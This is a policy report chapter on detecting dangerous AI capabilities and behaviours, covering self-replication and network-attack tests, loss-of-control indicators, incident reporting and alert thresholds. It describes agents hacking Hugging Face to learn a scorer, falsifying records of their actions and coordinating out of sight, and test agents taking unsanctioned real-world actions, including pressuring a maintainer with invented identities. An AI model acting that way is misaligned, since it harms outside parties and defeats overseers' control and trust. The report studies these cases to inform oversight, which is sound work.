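*Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. A model may fail a test because the instructions were unclear, it lacked a tool, or its safety training made it refuse. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend testing models at several stages of development, since testing only the finished model may reveal little about what it could do before safety training. They also recommend trying different instructions and extra training to reveal hidden abilities.

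Giving a model more attempts also helps. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Whether to count the average or the best attempt depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry without being caught needs only one success, but one whose failure would trigger an alarm may get only one chance.

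Testers can also let the model work for longer. Google DeepMind tests its models with additional computing power and with *scaffolding*, which is software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks. It aims to test the kind of systems that others are likely to build with the model. But a company may have only a few weeks for its tests, while thousands of outsiders can experiment for years after release. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities, so it says its tests need to be conservative.

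The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than its own staff. It can therefore judge whether a model can speed up AI development by checking whether its own research has sped up. Its Gemini 4 Argon report found no significant speed-up in the research process as a whole, although AI now automates some parts of it. This evidence is more direct than a test result, but it would reveal a speed-up only after it had begun.

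Good elicitation methods are also useful to criminals, so Shevlane and colleagues advise caution about sharing them. But if a company keeps its methods secret, outsiders have to trust that it tried hard enough. An independent tester with full access to the model could check this without publishing the methods. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which more attempts or better tools would not fix.

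### Parts of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked whether AI systems could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Its researchers divided this threat into four abilities: obtaining money or other resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping the copy running. In 2025 they published a test suite called RepliBench, with 20 groups of tasks that serve as proxies for parts of these abilities. In one, a model has to rent a server from a cloud company, and in others it has to get past the identity checks that such services use.

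Testing the parts of self-replication separately is safer than asking a model to escape, and it gives earlier results. Models would have kept scoring zero on a test of the whole process while they learned the parts one by one. According to the Institute, success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

The Institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. In the RepliBench study, models could rent servers and get past simple security to copy weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

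The average success rate on the parts also overstates success on the whole. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of the four abilities, and these were independent, it would manage all four only about 13% of the time. A model that scored 90% on three of them and zero on the fourth would average nearly 68%, but it could not replicate without help. A regulator should therefore look at the weakest necessary part as well as the average.

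How much lead time this series gave is unknown, because that depends on when a model first copies itself and survives outside a test. But the scores rose from almost nothing to a majority of tasks in about two years. A regulator who had set an alert at 20% would have received it while models still failed most of the tasks, whereas waiting for a complete replication would have given no advance notice.

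### A simulated network attack

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry association treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out such an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Unlike RepliBench, this test requires a model to complete the steps as one attack, so an early mistake can block everything that follows. Counting completed steps still measures the progress of a model that doesn't finish.

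With a budget of 10 million tokens, a version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. The Institute's researchers found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

With a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of the attack. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. At that success rate, an attacker with three tries would have about a 66% chance of finishing at least once.

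The lead time would have depended on where a regulator set the alert. An alert at the first completed steps would have given about 20 months of warning, while one at the halfway point would have given only about two, barely enough to arrange more tests. Earlier progress would also have been a poor guide to the final jump. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the average number of steps completed at the smaller budget rose by about 0.45 a month. At that pace, going from 16 to 22 steps would take more than a year. This comparison is rough because the budgets differ, but the forecast error is large enough to matter.

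Part of the problem is that steps vary in difficulty. If one hard step stops most models, the average barely moves until a model gets past it, then rises quickly. A designer who knows which step this is could get more warning by tracking how often models complete it than by tracking the average.

Finishing the simulated attack is better evidence that a model could break into a poorly defended network than into a well-run company's, because the simulated network had no staff looking for intruders and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. Once a model had finished, its developer could also no longer use this test for an inability argument, which cites a model's failure to finish as a sign of safety.

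### Risk tiers and forecasts in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns parts of this procedure into written commitments. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

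For each systemic risk they identify, signatories generally have to define *risk tiers*. These must be measurable and based on what models can do, although signatories may also base them on how models tend to behave or on estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories also have to describe the safeguards they expect to need at each tier and allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

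If a company must always define a tier that its model has not reached, it always has to say what it is watching for next. Google DeepMind's public framework shows why this matters, because it has only one critical level for cyberattacks. If a future Gemini model reached that level, the framework would have no higher one to watch for, and the company would have to define it.

Signatories to the Code must also estimate when they expect to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Google has signed the Code, but version 3.1 of its framework gives no dates for reaching its critical levels. Signatories may give the AI Office more than they publish, so the public can't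 tell from the framework whether Google has made a forecast.

These forecasts will probably be poor at first. The experts who expected models to match virologists only after 2030 were off by years, and extending a straight line through the network-attack scores would have given a date about a year off. But a company that commits to a date must also decide when its safeguards need to be ready, and the AI Office can later compare the date with what happened. If a company's models keep reaching tiers earlier than it predicted, the office has grounds to ask for earlier alerts and more frequent tests.

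## Warning behaviours and near misses

Loss of control depends on what an AI system does without being asked, which capability tests don't measure, so regulators also need to watch how systems behave. This behaviour is hard to test directly, because a model that breaks a rule when a tester tells it to is only following instructions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from incidents that developers and testers noticed while measuring something else.

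### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning to watch for an enemy's preparations. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies this method to AI systems that people can no longer restrain or correct, and proposes seven indicators.

| Indicator | What an observer would look for |
|---|---|
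| Scheming | A system covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to follow its developer's |
| Manipulation | It targets vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control |
| Deception | It systematically misleads people, by false statements or by leaving out key facts |
| Self-preserving behaviour | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions or help that nobody granted |
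| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a goal that succeeded in training but is not what its developer wanted |
| Model and behaviour drift | Its good behaviour gradually wears away during use |

The Institute separates an *indicator*, a behaviour that could in theory signal loss of control, from an *indication*, a documented case of that behaviour. For an analyst who fears an invasion, "field hospitals near the border" is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of one is an indication. The distinction stops analysts from counting a plausible fear as evidence.

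Six warning levels summarise the evidence. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. Level 1 covers indications that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have broken down, corrections no longer work, and the harm is large.

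The Institute says all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and real deployments. That puts the world past Level 1, with few steps left before Level 5. The Institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, but if it came suddenly, the level could jump from 2 to 5 with no warning in between.

The lower warning levels depend mostly on where incidents happen and how often. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 10 million tasks. If its users go from 10 million tasks a month to a billion, incidents rise from about one a month to 100, and the warning level rises too, although the agent has not changed. The higher level is reasonable because the total harm may well have grown, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are becoming less obedient. Conversely, one agent that copied itself beyond its developer's reach might count as an isolated incident at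 Level 2, even though it would be more dangerous than a hundred minor cases.

Only documented cases count, so the level can also rise because more researchers are looking, or stay low because a company does not look or does not publish. A designer could keep the seven indicators but replace the single level with separate records of how serious each behaviour was, how often it occurred per run, and whether people could stop it.

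### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. Agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in the process found a way to leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

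METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject any they had not obtained in the intended way. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

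These findings have limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

The incident is also hard to turn into a rate. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they made up at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI had launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Neither figure gives the chance that an agent working alone would attack a company, because the agents recruited and directed one another.

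An analyst could defend almost any level from 1 to 4 on the Institute's scale. The behaviour arose in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company, which suggests Level 2. The agents also took access that nobody had granted, worked together to evade human control, and tried to hide what they had done, all of which point to Level 4.

One explanation is that containment failed. OpenAI's barriers between the agents had a gap, the agents could reach an outside company, and impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for another way to pass. On this reading, the incident is mainly a warning about test environments, and developers should isolate agents more tightly and check tasks more carefully.

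But weak containment explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why hundreds of them tried. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

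A reader of that post offered a simpler explanation, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explanation doesn't assume hostility or a secret long-term plan. But a system that ignores limits whenever they prevent it from getting a passing score does not have the aims its developer intended. The containment and misalignment readings are therefore compatible, and the incident fits both.

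The cause still matters for predicting future behaviour. If impossible tasks caused most of the behaviour, it should be rare where tasks are solvable. If training had taught the agents to get a high score by any available means, similar behaviour could appear wherever software grades their work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that could help identify the cause, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators could also repeat the test with solvable tasks and repaired barriers to see whether agents still look for a way out. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

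### Rates and denominators

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents that summer. On 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a system on which they were testing AI agents with a hacking challenge. They stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

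AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, so readers can calculate a rate. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of the 122 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so dividing actions by runs would give a misleading 16%. The rate also varied greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
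| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour without another agent's help.

Sceptics can also object that the test provoked the behaviour. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, a combination the public does not get. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that there is no clear indication of it outside tests. The 8% figure therefore can't be used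 to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

AISI replies that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which justifies attention even without a reliable estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. A faulty prompt can't fully explain it, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also notes that developers run capable agents internally with special access, and harm could start there without the public using the model.

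Ordinary use is also becoming more like the test. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the agents people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

Another case also occurred during a test, but it weakens the objection further because nobody had given the model a hacking task. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

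### How to read silence

Five of the seven models had no incidents in 44 runs. How strongly this suggests that they are safer than the other two depends on the number of runs.

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability p in each run. The chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

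Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean runs are thus compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 events in a million uses.

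The five models together completed 44 runs without an incident, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on their overall incident rate. This is higher than the 3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five models averaged only about nine runs each, and a model as prone to unsanctioned action as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about 12% of the time. The clean records are therefore weak evidence that any one of these models behaves better than Mythos 5.

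The rule also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. A thousand runs of the same ten tasks reveal less than a thousand different tasks, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Testers must also notice every instance of the behaviour. If they catch only a quarter of cases, the upper bound is four times higher, at 12/n.

This last assumption failed in 2026. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran, so it detected its own incident through general security monitoring. It is now checking its past tests for behaviour it may have missed. A regulator who receives no incident reports from a company should therefore ask how many runs the company monitored, and how.

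### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

Few testers can do three million runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model refuses two harmful requests when each is tested once. It might refuse the first every time but comply with the second once in a thousand attempts, and the single tests would not show that the second is riskier.

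The researchers therefore estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. They did this by sampling many responses or, more cheaply, by calculating the probability of a particular response from the model itself. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests how these highest values grow as the number of requests rises. If p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n requests, then

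−log(−log p) = c + k × log n

The researchers estimated c and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then used the line to forecast p for a much larger n. If p is written as a negative power of ten, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion.

Suppose the riskiest request in a typical hundred draws a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10^−6), and the riskiest in a thousand does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 should draw a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could make this forecast before seeing any harmful answers.

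Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give developers a false sense of security, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

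They also applied the method to misaligned behaviour, asking a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer under the worst of 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

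The method depends on test requests being typical of those the model will receive after release. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, so a forecast based on their early attempts may be too low. The researchers checked extrapolations of at most a thousandfold. Popular models handle billions of requests a day, and forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion would mean extrapolating a millionfold.

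*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each request, and again uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk from new requests. The study took 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 ways, and used a random 30% of the versions to make forecasts about the rest. Both groups probably contained many versions of the same requests, which would make forecasting easier than with unfamiliar requests.

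These methods work better for chatbots than for groups of agents. A developer can sample thousands of answers to a short question, but a run that lasts for days is expensive to repeat. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent's behaviour also depended on what hundreds of other agents had already posted, so no list of separate requests would have revealed the risk.

### Reporting near misses

A near miss can warn other people only if they hear about it. Under California's SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the reporting threshold as high, because the law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the mandatory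 reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

Companies have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. Recommendations that California published in November 2026 would shorten the 15-day limit to 48 hours and extend reporting to more kinds of incident, CalMatters reports. When Governor Newsom commissioned them, he asked how the rules could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hacks.

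Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. It then assigned an official to design a disclosure process. The practices federal agencies have published for handling incidents during AI training are voluntary.

Widening the scope would probably achieve more than shortening the deadline. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and was winding down by the next day, so even a 48-hour report would have come too late to stop it. A report would mainly have prompted other developers to check their own tests, but under the existing rules the state would not have received one, whatever the deadline. A very short deadline also leads to mistakes in early reports. METR's researchers returned to OpenAI twice after their first visit, partly because they had received incomplete data. A regulator could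 ask for a brief notice within 48 hours and a fuller account later.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined why reporting rules miss incidents. They designed eight criteria, such as whether AI helped cause the incident, whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness, and how severe the harm was. They applied the criteria to ten cases to decide which needed an international response. Five did, two needed an alert to other countries, and three needed no action.

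One alert concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin required no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The test was small and the researchers applied their own criteria, so the results don't establish how often real rules fail. Their comparison of the cases with existing laws is more useful because it identifies four patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents.

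Many rules apply only once harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. But the developer may detect the theft and never learn what the thief did next. Gomez and colleagues found only one SB 53 trigger that requires no confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls. By contrast, international health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

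Rules also tend to treat each incident separately. At the peak of one episode in 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. An assessor looking at one image at a time might rate the harm as moderate, but the combined harm was severe. EU rules for financial companies address this problem by requiring them to group computer failures with the same cause.

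Some legal definitions are too vague to apply. The EU AI Act covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can't easily tell from its own data when one has occurred. SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more clearly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but this excludes many serious events. For example, a breach that caused psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both limits.

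Finally, reporting rules are designed for separate events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule triggered by any such case would be triggered constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest responding instead to an abnormal rise in the rate, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. Regulators would first need companies to define the harm in the same way and measure it continuously.

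Aviation authorities investigate near misses as well as crashes, and their investigations are not meant to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires near-miss reports. AI developers are often the only ones who can see a near miss, and they have little reason to publicise it. METR admits it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its wording decisions.

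Legal action could make companies more reluctant to report. In the week that California published its recommendations, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. People harmed by an attack have a good claim to a remedy, but a company that expects its report to become evidence against it may look less carefully for incidents. One compromise would bar the state from using a promptly filed near-miss report against the company that filed it, but let prosecutors use evidence they find themselves.

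## Setting the level that triggers action

A test score or an incident report can trigger action only once somebody has decided which scores or reports should start a response. Where to set that threshold depends on how common the danger is, how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do, and how long the response takes to prepare.

### How common the danger is

Suppose 1 AI system in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous systems while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 systems, the test would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the flagged systems would be dangerous.

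This calculation is an example of *Bayes' theorem*. In words, the chance that a flagged system is dangerous equals the number of dangerous flagged systems divided by the number of all flagged systems. If p is the base rate, h is the share of dangerous systems that the test flags, and f is the share of harmless systems that it flags, then

chance of danger after a flag = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

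Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

People easily confuse the 90% with the 15%. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 of 100 doctors made this mistake with a cancer test. One patient in 100 had cancer, and the test caught 80% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy patients. These doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive result at about 75%, when it was about 7.5%.

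### What mistakes cost

A 15% chance of danger can still justify action. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If q is the chance that a system is dangerous, given all the evidence so far, then acting costs (1 − q) × F on average, because acting is a mistake only if the system is harmless. Doing nothing costs q × M on average. In words, a regulator should act when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, which happens when

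q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger for action is a 1/101 probability of danger, or about 1%. A system with a 15% chance of being dangerous is far above that level, and would justify action even if a miss were only six times as bad as a false alarm.

Acting against all 1,000 systems would produce 990 false alarms, at a cost of 990F. Ignoring all of them would produce ten misses, at a cost of 1,000F. Acting only on those the test flags would produce about 50 false alarms and one miss, at a cost of about 150F. Most of the saving comes from the 94% of systems that pass. Their chance of being dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so the regulator can safely leave them alone.

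Doctors have had a version of this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who advised treating a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the good that treatment does for a sick patient, and H is the harm it does to a healthy one. This is the same formula with B in place of M and H in place of F. The medical version makes it clearer that M should include only the harm that the response would prevent, minus any losses the response itself causes. If pausing a dangerous model's release would prevent only half the damage, M halves and the trigger rises from about 1% to about 2%.

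Doctors rarely use the formula, partly because its answers often look implausible compared with what they do in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues think one reason is that people count the same uncertainty twice. AI analysts could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of models could help a criminal make a weapon, and one in 1,000 of those would lead to an attack that costs $10 billion. If "dangerous" means that a model has the ability, the chance of danger is 10% and a miss costs $10 million on average. If it means that an attack will happen, the chance is 0.01% and a miss costs $10 billion. An analyst who combined the 0.01% with the $10 million would count the one-in-1,000 chance twice and make the risk look 1,000 times smaller than it is.

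Many developers don't estimate M, because they mostly consider whether harm is possible at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers also measure a model's added risk against different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change M considerably. If rivals already offer a similar model, a company can argue that its release adds little harm, and set a higher trigger. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

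False alarms mostly hurt the developer, through lost sales and delays, while misses mostly hurt the public, so a developer that sets its own trigger has a reason to set it too high. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators may also choose to treat one large disaster as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people. For an accident that kills 1,000, or 100 times as many, it accepts only one in a billion, a chance 10,000 times smaller.

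### Catching more dangers means more false alarms

Most tests produce a score, so the designer has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous systems but also flags more harmless ones. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast X-rays. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5% might catch 80% of cancers and flag 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2% might catch 95% of cancers but flag 50% of healthy women.

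Analysts plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off, a method that engineers first used to assess radar in the Second World War. The curve rises from the cut-off that flags no one to the cut-off that flags everyone. Changing the cut-off only selects a different point on the same curve, so a designer who wants more hits without more false alarms needs a better test.

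Whether a lower cut-off is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a test of AI systems has the same error rates as the X-rays, and 1% of 1,000 systems are dangerous. The lower cut-off would catch one or two more dangerous systems and flag about 300 more harmless ones, so a miss would have to be about 200 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the change. If 10% of the systems were dangerous, it would catch 15 more and wrongly flag 270 more, and a miss would have to be only 18 times as bad.

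Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best cut-off. For any score, one can ask how many times more often a dangerous system gets that score than a harmless one does. Call this ratio S. A high S means strong evidence of danger. In words, S at the best cut-off equals the odds against danger multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

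S = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

If 1% of systems are dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, S is about 1, so the regulator should flag any score that is more common among dangerous systems than among harmless ones. This is the F / (F + M) rule restated for scores.

*Better Decisions through Science* (2000), an article for general readers by the same three researchers, describes what happens when people set cut-offs without this kind of analysis. Cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that a very low cut-off would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft, even though a missed crack can kill everyone on board. Cockpit alarms already go off so often that pilots might ignore a real emergency. The harm from a false alarm therefore includes some loss of trust in the next warning, and a designer who treats F as fixed will underestimate it.

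Health officials also reused a cut-off for the wrong purpose. They set the cut-offs for HIV antibody tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm wastes only a pint. Laboratories then used the same cut-offs to test people, for whom a false alarm is frightening, and to test groups with very different infection rates. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it used a filter's cut-off to decide which models to release.

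### Cheap responses first

The cost rule gives a different trigger for each response. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before starting toxic chemotherapy. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model that Pauker helped develop in 1980, which includes the option of testing and sets two levels of probability. The doctor does nothing below the lower level, orders a test between the two, and treats without further testing above the higher one.

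A regulator can set a series of triggers in the same way. At each step, F is the extra cost of moving up to the next response if the system is harmless, and M is the extra harm prevented if it is dangerous. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Extra cost if harmless | Extra harm prevented if dangerous | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests more thoroughly | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
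| Restrict access and tighten security | $20 million | $380 million | 5% |
| Postpone release by six months | $300 million | $700 million | 30% |

Postponing release prevents the most harm in this example, but it has the highest trigger because postponing on a false alarm is so expensive. With a single trigger, the regulator would have to either postpone many harmless releases or ignore weak signals that justify another test.

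Many industries already use two risk limits. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics call this standard vague. Koessler and colleagues suggest that for AI, crossing a risk limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to bring in outside testers. These responses are a small enough burden to justify a low trigger even when the risk estimate is poor.

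### Leaving enough time

Action can come too late even if the trigger level reflects the right trade-offs. Developers therefore set alert thresholds below their capability thresholds, and they can use simple arithmetic to work out how far below they need to be.

Suppose a measured ability doubles every D months, testers measure it every T months, and safeguards take R months to build. In the worst case, the ability passes the alert level just after a test. The developer doesn't find out until the next test, T months later, and then needs another R months to prepare. During that time the ability doubles (T + R) / D times. In words, the alert level should equal the danger level divided by the growth expected between one test and the completion of the safeguards:

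alert level = danger level / 2^((T + R) / D)

If tests come every three months and safeguards take three months to put in place, the alert should be at about 55% of the danger level when capability doubles every seven months, and at about 35% when it doubles every four months. If a model would become dangerous when it could complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the alert should be at 22 hours for the seven-month doubling time and 14 hours for the four-month one.

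| Months between tests | Months to build safeguards | Alert if ability doubles every 7 months | Alert if ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 55% | 35% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 13% |
| 6 | 12 | 17% | 4% |

T should include the time it takes to run the tests and analyse the results, as well as the time it takes to build safeguards. A month saved on testing therefore has the same effect as a month saved on building safeguards. A very low alert, such as one at 4% of the danger level, is not much use because it would go off for many models that pose no immediate threat. A developer that needs a year to build its safeguards would therefore do better to start before any alert.

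The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling, such as the length of a task. A test score capped at 100% will stop doubling as it approaches the cap, even if the ability it measures keeps growing.

Setting the alert this way also assumes that the ability grows steadily at a known rate. If a developer sets the alert at 55% of the danger level, based on a seven-month doubling time, but the ability starts to double every four months, it will reach the danger level about 3.4 months after the alert level instead of six. Up to three of those months may pass before the next test, which could leave less than two weeks to build safeguards that take three months. In its safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, OpenAI warns that self-improving AI systems could create new risks faster than its oversight could handle. A cautious developer would therefore use the fastest growth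 rate it considers plausible, not the average of past years.

Sudden jumps are worse, because no alert level helps if a single new model passes both the alert level and the danger level. With the alert set at 55% of the danger level, this could happen whenever a new model is more than 1.8 times as capable as the last one tested. Testing partway through training would help if the ability grows during training, but not if it appears only when someone gives the finished model better tools.

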